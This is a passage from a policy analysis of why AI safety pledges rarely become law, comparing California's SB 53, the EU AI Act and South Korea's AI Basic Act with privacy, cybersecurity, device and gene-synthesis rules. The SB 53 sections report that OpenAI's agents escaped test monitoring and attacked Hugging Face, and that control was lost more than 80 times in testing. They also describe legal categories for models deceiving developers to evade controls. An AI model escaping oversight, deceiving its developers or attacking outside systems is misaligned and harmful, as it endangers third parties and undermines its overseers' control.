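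Stanciuc notes that the Call set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considered it too weak. It also contains no dates, although the Seoul summit had shown that setting a date could produce results. Less than a month later, Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in backing another set of promises, the ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them.

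### Why the texts rarely become bills

Diplomats write a declaration so that every government in the room can sign it. Any government can therefore block wording it dislikes, and the easiest way to satisfy an objector is to add "as appropriate" or remove the sentence. A bill, by contrast, must specify who owes what to whom. The Bletchley text contained no duty that civil servants could have turned into a clause of a bill.

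Each summit also has a different host and therefore a different agenda. Britain wanted to discuss extreme risks, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. No permanent secretariat carried unfinished business from one meeting to the next. Governments that had promised proposals at Seoul could drop them because the French hosts had little interest in asking for them.

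A summit declaration also does not have to go before a parliament. States that sign a treaty usually have to ratify it, often with their legislature's consent, and may need to change domestic law first. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 works this way. Without this process, governments can agree declarations quickly, but no legislator has to decide whether the country's laws are adequate to keep the promise.

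Defenders of the summits can argue that laws need common terms and competent institutions, and that the meetings supplied both. They are partly right. AISI came out of Bletchley, and the network of institutes launched at Seoul still exists under a new name. The Paris Call gives the network a role in making test results comparable. RUSI's commentary on the "safety winter" also cited promising early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers would adopt a safety framework much like the one promised at Seoul.

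The clearest trace of the summits in any law is in the EU's AI Act. Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital cites "international approaches" without naming the summit, and recitals explain a law rather than impose duties. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so Bletchley supplied some of its wording but did not cause it. When California's legislature required large developers to publish a framework, it described such documents as an existing industry practice. The summits seem to have influenced these laws more through the practices companies had started than through government declarations.

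### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by calling for a worldwide framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop it within a year and set up independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, quotes a more modest request to "begin discussions". The proposed framework includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines had been, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

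Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue a deadline that falls eleven months later. The call has no legal force, and any framework would have little effect on frontier models without the United States and China, where most of them come from.

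AI's risks cross borders, since a dangerous model built in one country can do harm in another, but a country can still legislate before others do. The usual justification for going through the UN, or any summit, is that no country can manage AI alone. A South Korean minister said this at Seoul, as Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) reported, and the Paris Call repeats it. South Korea nonetheless passed a broad AI law seven months after the minister's remark. Barbados has far less market power, yet its prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the November summit that a buyer's ability to shut off an AI system should be "a condition of the sale". Macron similarly proposed making acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access, which would require a law in each market that adopted it.

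The fear of losing investment is a better reason to wait, but each government's waiting makes it worse for the others. In the earlier example, a testing rule brought a country benefits worth 5 and cost it 8 in lost investment if it acted alone, or 2 if its rivals acted too. If q is the chance that the rivals follow, the country can expect to gain

5 − [2q + 8(1 − q)] = 6q − 3

so it should legislate only if it thinks the chance is above one half. A summit could help by raising q, for instance if governments promised to introduce bills by the same date. None of the texts since Bletchley contains such a promise. Each summit that passes without one gives governments more reason to expect that they would be acting alone, as Britain's business secretary argued when warning about access to foreign models.

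## Where a statute did follow: California, the European Union and South Korea

Explaining why proposals fail requires comparing them with proposals that became law. Companies objected to most of the binding rules that governments later dropped, but if they objected just as strongly to the rules that passed, their objections cannot be the whole explanation. A cause of failure should be weaker or absent where a bill became law. Such places are uncommon, and only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues collected were in binding law.

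California, the European Union and South Korea have each passed a statute that covers frontier models. Three cases are too few to prove what makes a bill succeed, especially as one is an American state and another a union of 27 countries. But a single case can show that an obstacle can be overcome. South Korea, for instance, gets most of its frontier models from abroad, so dependence on foreign developers does not rule out a law.

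### California: a veto, an expert report and a narrower bill

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have set audit standards and updated the list of models covered.

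California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight of the state's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reprints most of the veto message. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said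 that a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency, an incident reporting system, stronger whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, in the legislature. On 9 July he expanded it to include the group's ideas on transparency, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

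PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* records a unanimous 37–0 Senate vote in May, but that vote came before the July expansion added the bill's main duties. The final text passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

California is the clearest case so far of a government that delayed legislating to learn more and then passed a law. Newsom paid for research, received the results within nine months and signed a law that drew on them. Sunak's government in Britain also said it needed to understand the risks first, but neither it nor its successors set a deadline for doing so.

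Learning does not explain everything in the final text. Amendments of 5 September removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, despite the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The revenue threshold for the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, although the group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

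The amendments also cast some doubt on the reasons Newsom gave for the veto. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and covers no smaller models, so his objection about a false sense of security applies to it at least as much. The two bills differed mainly in how much they required of developers.

### Which promises became duties

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that the company and its main rivals already followed. The White House pledges of 2023 had covered many of the same practices.

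| Practice | White House pledges, 2023 | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Promised | Required, with no release if the risk was unreasonable | The developer must publish its own method and follow it |
| Outside checks | Promised, with no named auditor | Independent audits | The developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Protecting model weights | Promised | Safeguards required before training | The developer must describe its safeguards and follow them |
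| Reports on each new model | Promised | Safety records, redacted for the public | Required before or at release |
| Telling the government about dangers | Promised in general terms | Records open to the Attorney General | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Promised | None | None |
| Shutting a model down | Not mentioned | Required | None |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Required | Required for staff who work on safety risks |

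SB 53 lets each large developer write its own rules and holds it to them. A company must explain how it defines a dangerous capability, how it tests for one and what it does if it finds one, but the statute does not prescribe the answers. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the law adds obligation and delegation to the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, but leaves precision to the company.

SB 53 does less than SB 1047 would have, but it addresses a problem with voluntary frameworks. Anthropic's letter warned that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework, so it can no longer make such cuts quietly.

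SB 53's penalties are light. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the full duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost if the model caused harm, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Business groups still called SB 53's maximum excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for 60 days to correct any breach before the state could impose a penalty, but the legislature did not grant this.

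Whistleblower protection is one of the few duties with no counterpart in the pledges. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure reporting channels but found the protections inadequate overall. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. The September amendments removed contractors, so an outside tester who discovers a danger has no protection under the Act.

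### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and a dispute over it began within six weeks. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the model without them. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and said this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

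Before 2026, this dispute would have been about a company's reputation. SB 53 made it a legal dispute, but because the law lets companies write their own rules, a company that has written an unclear rule can choose the reading that suits it. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, which would make a breach harder to prove.

A more serious gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

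- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category might have applied, but Pho reports that the state decided the attack did not meet the threshold. The September 2025 amendments had limited several of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm, so a broader draft might have covered the attack. Wiener said that Newsom should have chosen SB 1047.

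OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company wanted a narrow definition covering only conduct that could breach an outsider's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI was facing an investigation and had an obvious reason to look cooperative, but its request still shows that industry opposition to a law can fade once the law exists and its weaknesses embarrass the companies it covers.

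The state then turned to older laws. The California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the state sued in November. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still invoke SB 53.

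The suit uses a public promise against the company that made it, much as the Federal Trade Commission did with Snapchat. It also shows a gap in California's reporting rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. If the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, most of the others probably did too, and the state had to learn about them by subpoena.

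Newsom has since signed another California bill, SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill revives the idea of outside checks, which was dropped from SB 53. In October 2026, after questioning AI company executives, state lawmakers called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

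New York's legislature also passed a safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to follow California's law. The rewritten law keeps the 72-hour deadline but cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

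### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A company could therefore build a model for no particular purpose and leave its customers to comply.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap in the draft AI Act hard to ignore, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of models like the one behind it. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The dispute was over the same choice between soft and hard law that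 other governments faced, and it could have stopped the whole Act from passing.

In December the negotiators agreed that the Act would contain the duties and a code of practice would explain how to meet them. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, three months before the European elections.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand access to a model to run its own tests, a power that neither California nor Britain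 has. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A voluntary code with a statute behind it

The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, after independent experts had drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary but has legal consequences under the statute. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties, while a company that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties in some other way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

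OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

Segerson and Miceli's p, the probability of legislation, is 1 here because the law has already passed. A company gains from signing the code if following it costs less than proving compliance another way. In the earlier example, an election cut the value of signing from $60 million to $10 million. Here, that could happen only if the new majority changed the Act. AIDA was meant to give Canada's voluntary code the same support, but the bill died.

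The code can also be more detailed than a statute. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. California's law might not require a report of a similar breach that injured nobody. But the EU's rules may also fail to cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research or development before putting them on the market. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, but it is unclear how far the Commission could enforce that for an unreleased model.

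Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU rules that found gaps in what developers must report. Developers have no duty to disclose near misses, and neither system provides a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report separately.

How far the code reaches beyond Europe is also debatable. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. The first argument is stronger for disclosure, but the second seems stronger for safety testing, since a developer that evaluates a model for Europe has also evaluated the model it sells elsewhere.

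### The digital omnibus

The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, which gave opponents time to change them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, which led to the revised schedule that Prabhakar and colleagues record.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
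| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay mainly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The duties would therefore have begun before anyone could say exactly what they required. A statute that waits for secondary rules has the same weakness. Politics also mattered, because dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules, and the Commission had made competitiveness a priority. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when the Act passed and when it proposed the delay,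 so a change of leader cannot explain the decision. Canada and Australia had turned against new AI rules for similar economic reasons earlier in 2025.

Passing a statute therefore did not prevent the EU from retreating, but it made the retreat slower and more visible. Trump ended Biden's order in an afternoon, whereas the Commission had to publish a proposal and win votes in Parliament and among the member states. That took most of a year, and everyone could see which duties were late and by how much. Schwab and colleagues report that the policy analyst Anton Leicht considers the Act to have faltered and its enforcement against frontier developers to be politically fragile. His first claim is fair for high-risk uses, but the delay did not apply to the rules on frontier models.

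It is harder to tell whether those rules work. The Commission could begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, and the four months since then are too short for a contested investigation of a large developer. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### South Korea: a law passed during a presidential crisis

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached Yoon eleven days later. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions, and the next day impeached the acting president.

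The crisis had little to do with the vote. An earlier AI bill had lapsed in May 2024, when the previous Assembly's term ended, and members of both main parties quickly introduced new ones. The Assembly's science and technology committee merged 19 bills into one and approved it on 26 November, a week before martial law was declared. By December the Assembly only had to finish passing a bill that both parties wanted. Acting presidents vetoed several bills that winter but let this one become law.

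Most of the Act promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting data centres, training data and research, and the duties it imposes are modest. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI or a "high-impact" system, such as one used in health care or hiring, and providers of high-impact systems must manage the risks and keep a person in charge. For systems above a computing threshold, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea to deal with the ministry.

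The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a foreign developer would hardly leave the South Korean market to avoid it. The Act therefore doesn't test the British fear that companies will withhold models from countries where compliance is expensive.

Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election of June 2025, and the Act took effect under his government on 22 January 2026. Lee had no reason to repeal a law that his party's legislators had supported. But start-ups complained that they were not ready, and the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The ministry did this through its enforcement policy, without asking the Assembly to amend the Act. The grace period runs until late January 2027 at the earliest, so for the rest of 2026 companies had legal duties with almost no risk of a penalty.

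### What carried the bills through

| | California | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text | SB 1047 and the expert report | The Commission's 2021 draft | 19 bills and an earlier one that lapsed |
| Support in the legislature | Dominated by one party | Broad coalition | Nearly unanimous |
| Who kept the proposal going | Its sponsor in the Senate | The Commission | An Assembly committee and the science ministry |
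| What made it easier for companies | No audits, low penalties | A code they helped to shape | Industrial support, very low fines |

An existing draft helped in all three places because legislators could act when an opportunity came. Britain and Australia never published a draft. Canada did, but its bill still died, so a draft is not enough. A large majority is not enough either, since Labour had one in Britain, as Democrats do in California's legislature, but produced no bill.

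Whether companies accept a law seems to matter less than ministers tend to suggest. Anthropic's support helped SB 53, but the main business groups still opposed it or wanted more changes. Most frontier developers accepted the EU's code only after the Act had passed. Britain still had no bill by late 2026, although OpenAI was by then asking governments for binding rules.

Narrow duties made it easier to pass a law in California and South Korea. In California, Wiener's light bill passed after his more demanding one failed. Canada's AIDA and Britain's planned bill were both expanded to cover more subjects before they stalled. The EU's AI Act is an exception because it gained duties on general-purpose models during negotiations and still passed, though only after the objecting governments got part of what they wanted through the code of practice.

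The most consistent difference is that these bills did not depend on one minister. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener could introduce another bill in January without the governor's permission. The Korean Assembly could merge and pass its own members' bills while the presidency was collapsing. The Commission's draft was under consideration for three years and did not lapse at the end of a session. In Britain and Australia, an AI bill needed ministers to draft it and give it time, so it stopped when they lost interest. Members of the US Congress can also revive a bill without the president, but they need 60 votes in the Senate, a requirement that California's legislature does not have.

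SB 53's first change of government will come in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office. The next governor cannot revoke the law alone, and the elected Attorney General decides whether to enforce it. Congress is the greater threat because it could preempt SB 53 before the Attorney General has won any penalties under it.

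## The same problem in privacy, cybersecurity, connected devices and gene synthesis

Governments chose between voluntary rules and statutes for other technologies long before ChatGPT, and the results of some of those choices can be traced over decades. American officials left websites to regulate their own privacy practices in the 1990s, and in 2010 they published guidance for companies that make synthetic DNA. Neither step led to a national law for the whole industry. Voluntary rules on cybersecurity and on internet-connected devices did become binding, although the cybersecurity rules mainly bind the government itself.

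| Field | Voluntary text | What became binding | Effect of a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, US | Website self-regulation, 1990s; Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, 2012 | No general federal law | A new chairman withdrew the regulator's request for a law |
| Cybersecurity, US | NIST framework, 2014 | Use by federal agencies, from 2017 | A president of the other party made it compulsory |
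| Connected devices, UK | Code of practice, 2018 | Three security duties, from April 2024 | Work continued under four prime ministers |
| Gene synthesis, US | Screening guidance, 2010 | A condition of research funding, due in full by October 2027 | A long delay, then a stricter version |

### Two failed attempts at a privacy law

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a website for breaking its own privacy policy, but had no general power to make a site adopt one. It left that to the industry and checked how well self-regulation was working by surveying sites for four practices: telling visitors what data the site collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping the data secure. In results published in May 2000, only 20% of a random sample of sites that collected personal data followed all four practices at least in part.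 Among the busiest sites the figure was 42%. The commission, which had advised Congress against a law a year earlier, voted 3–2 to ask for one.

Congress had not acted when George W. Bush became president in January 2001. His choice as FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, took over in June and withdrew the request in October. Muris argued that nobody yet knew how to write a workable privacy law, citing a 1999 Act on banks' use of customer data that had produced a flood of notices few customers understood. He wanted to enforce existing laws and promised to increase the resources for doing so by 50%. These arguments were reasonable, but most had been available in May 2000, and the commission had published no new survey in between. The change of leadership explains the reversal better than any change in the evidence, though the attacks of 11 September had also turned Congress's attention to security.

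The FTC's support might not have been enough to pass a privacy law. In 2002 a Senate committee approved an online privacy bill without that support, but the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did act to protect Muris's main privacy project, a national list of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. When a court ruled in September 2003 that the FTC lacked the authority to run the list, Congress granted that authority within a week. By then people had registered more than 50 million numbers, so every legislator had constituents who would notice if the list disappeared.

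Barack Obama's White House tried again in February 2012 with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of seven principles that included control over what personal data companies collect and a right to see and correct it. Obama promised to "work with Congress to put them into law" (quoted in Liu). Until Congress acted, the Commerce Department would bring companies and consumer groups together to write codes of conduct. Once a company publicly adopted a code, the FTC could treat a breach as deception. The first code, on privacy notices in mobile apps, came out in 2013. In 2015 consumer groups walked out of talks on facial recognition because companies would not accept a general rule that they needed people's consent before identifying them.

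The administration did not publish a draft bill until 2015, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Companies thought it would hold back innovation, while consumer groups objected that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Liu records that no member of Congress would sponsor it, so it was never introduced. Democrats had controlled the Senate during the three-year delay, but the Republican House would probably have stopped a bill then too.

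When Donald Trump took office in 2017, there was a privacy regulation to repeal but no privacy statute. In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission had required broadband companies to get customers' consent before selling their browsing histories. Congress cancelled the rule the following spring under the Congressional Review Act, which allows a simple majority to strike down a recent regulation and bars the agency from issuing a similar one. If the Biden administration had finished its rule on reports from AI developers before Trump's second inauguration, Congress could have used the same procedure against it, so the rule would have had less protection than the ordinary repeal process suggests.

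Some states passed privacy laws when Congress did not. In 2018 a California property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot. Legislators passed a privacy law in about a week so that he would withdraw the measure. Companies that had resisted a statute for years accepted this one because the ballot measure was stricter and harder to amend. The spread of general privacy laws, to about twenty states by 2025, gave companies a reason to want a single federal law. In July 2022 a House committee approved such a bill by 53 votes to 2, but Californians objected to losing their stronger law and the bill never reached the floor. The AI bills of 2026 ran into the same dispute over preempting state law.

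### How a voluntary cybersecurity framework became compulsory for agencies

The cybersecurity framework also began after legislation failed. In 2012 the Senate considered a bill to secure critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. Its sponsors had already replaced compulsory standards with voluntary ones to win over business groups, but in August the bill got only 52 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. In February 2013 Obama signed an executive order telling NIST, the standards agency, to write a voluntary framework with industry. NIST published it a year later. It sorts security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards.

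Liu traces how the framework then became binding on federal agencies in stages. An Act of December 2014 gave NIST a continuing role in developing such standards but kept them voluntary. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. Every agency already had an inspector general who carried out the audit and a chief information officer who answered for the results, so the change needed no new staff or money. Agencies began to organise their work around the framework because auditors were going to score them on it.

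In May 2017 Trump ordered agency heads to use the NIST cybersecurity framework and made them personally accountable for managing cyber risk. Each agency had 90 days to report to the White House budget office on how it was applying the framework, and the office could flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly. Within four months of taking office, a Republican president had made a Democratic predecessor's voluntary framework compulsory for federal agencies. The framework had industry support and a basis in statute, and it imposed no requirements on companies that might have complained to the new administration.

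It also spread into state law. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that protects a company from some lawsuits after a data breach if its security programme followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's. For example, if hackers steal a retailer's customer records and the customers sue for negligence, the retailer can defend itself by proving that it had followed the framework. Liu lists similar laws in Iowa, Connecticut and Utah. None of these laws compels a company to adopt a framework, but they make adoption more valuable.

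The framework is still voluntary for most privately owned infrastructure. In 2020, six years after it was published, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for infrastructure had not determined how widely companies in their sectors used it. The government did not know how many power companies or hospitals followed the framework, although it could score its own departments on it.

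### Could the government bind only itself?

According to Liu, the outcomes differed because the cybersecurity framework became mandatory only for bodies the executive branch already controlled, while Obama's privacy principles were meant for companies across the whole economy. The government "isn’t Facebook’s customer and doesn’t fund Google’s ...", Liu writes, so it needed Congress. Privacy law follows the same pattern, since a statute has restricted what federal agencies may do with personal records since 1974, but private companies have never faced an equivalent general law.

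The explanation needs qualifying, because the government's control over its own agencies also came from Congress. A 2002 Act already required agencies to follow NIST's security standards and undergo a yearly evaluation. Trump's order added a new framework to these duties, a much smaller step than regulating an industry for the first time.

The government has also imposed binding rules on private companies when an older statute allowed it. After criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration used powers Congress had granted after the September 11 attacks to order pipeline operators to report cyberattacks and strengthen their defences. Congress has also passed privacy laws for particular groups, including one for children under 13 in 1998. So Obama needed a statute because the executive lacked control over private companies, but that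 doesn't explain why Congress didn't pass one.

The content of the rules also mattered. A company that follows the cybersecurity framework protects itself from thieves, so its interests roughly match the government's. Privacy rules limit the data that advertising companies make money from, so those companies would have resisted them even if the government had been a large customer.

Suppliers are an intermediate case. A government can set conditions in their contracts without a new law, but it still has to check compliance, and the conditions can take years to take hold. The Pentagon required military contractors that handled sensitive information to meet a related NIST standard by the end of 2017, but for the most part they judged their own compliance. Officials later concluded that many had not met the standard. They designed a certification scheme with outside assessors for the more sensitive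 work, and began to write it into new contracts only in November 2025.

### Connected devices: a British code that became an Act

In October 2016 attackers took control of hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to make major websites unreachable. Two years later the British government published a voluntary code of practice for manufacturers. The first three of its 13 guidelines were to avoid default passwords, give outsiders a way to report security flaws and keep software updated. Earlier in 2018 ministers had said they would prefer the market to fix the problem but would make the guidelines compulsory if it did not do so quickly.

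Only HP and the smart-home business Centrica Hive had publicly committed to the code when it appeared. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked whether makers of consumer devices offered a way to report flaws. Fewer than one in ten did in 2018, and the share was still below one in five in 2020, although setting up a contact page costs very little. The free-riding that Segerson and Miceli describe probably explains why the threat of a law had so little effect on an industry with thousands of manufacturers.

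The government consulted on regulation in May 2019 and announced in January 2020 that it would legislate. It introduced the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill in November 2021, and the bill became law in December 2022. Regulations followed in September 2023, and the duties began on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code.

During that time Britain had four prime ministers, Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak. Five people held the post of digital secretary between the publication of the code and the passage of the Act. All were Conservatives, so none had a partisan reason to drop a predecessor's policy. That doesn't fully explain why the device policy survived, because Britain's AI bill stalled under a single party too. The device policy was also easier to take over, because a new minister inherited a written code, consultation results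 and a European technical standard based largely on the code, and needed only to approve the next step. The government also put the device rules in the same bill as measures to speed up broadband construction, which ministers wanted for economic reasons. Combining subjects slowed Canada's AI bill and Britain's planned one, but here it gave ministers another reason to find time for the bill.

The duties are much narrower than the code. Of the 13 guidelines, three became law in some form:

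- A device may not have a universal or easily guessed default password.
- The manufacturer must publish a way to report security flaws.
- The manufacturer must state the minimum period for which the device will get security updates.

The third duty does not set a minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer could lawfully promise them for only a few months, as long as it told customers. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament.

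The Act covers devices made abroad by placing duties on importers and retailers as well as manufacturers. A British shop, for example, may not sell a camera that lacks a statement of compliance. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. California had acted earlier, with a law against shared default passwords that took effect in January 2020. Manufacturers could meet both sets of rules with the same product, and compliance cost far less than leaving the British market.

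Government purchasing rules alone would have reached very few of these companies, because households buy most doorbells and baby monitors. Liu's explanation does not cover this case, because the government had a majority in Parliament and could pass a law binding firms it did not buy from.

### Gene synthesis: fourteen years from guidance to a funding condition

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox virus's genome and had it delivered to a house in London. That December, an official US advisory board recommended that the government mandate common standards for screening orders and tie federal research money to suppliers that met them (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A working group of federal agencies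 chose voluntary guidance instead, because it would be easier to update than legislation and would not require a regulator.

The guidance, issued in October 2010, asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to verify their customers' identities and compare each order with the genomes of pathogens and toxins that the law already controlled. If the closest match was to one of these, the guidance asked the supplier to find out what the customer wanted the DNA for, and to contact the FBI if the answer did not resolve the concern. Five suppliers had already formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009, with a similar screening protocol of their own.

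Uptake of voluntary gene synthesis screening was far better than uptake of the British device code. Epstein and colleagues record that a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found pervasive voluntary compliance. Good compliance may have made a law seem less urgent, as the models of self-regulation predict, but there is little sign that companies screened to prevent one. The founders of an earlier industry consortium wanted sensible rules in place before anything went wrong.

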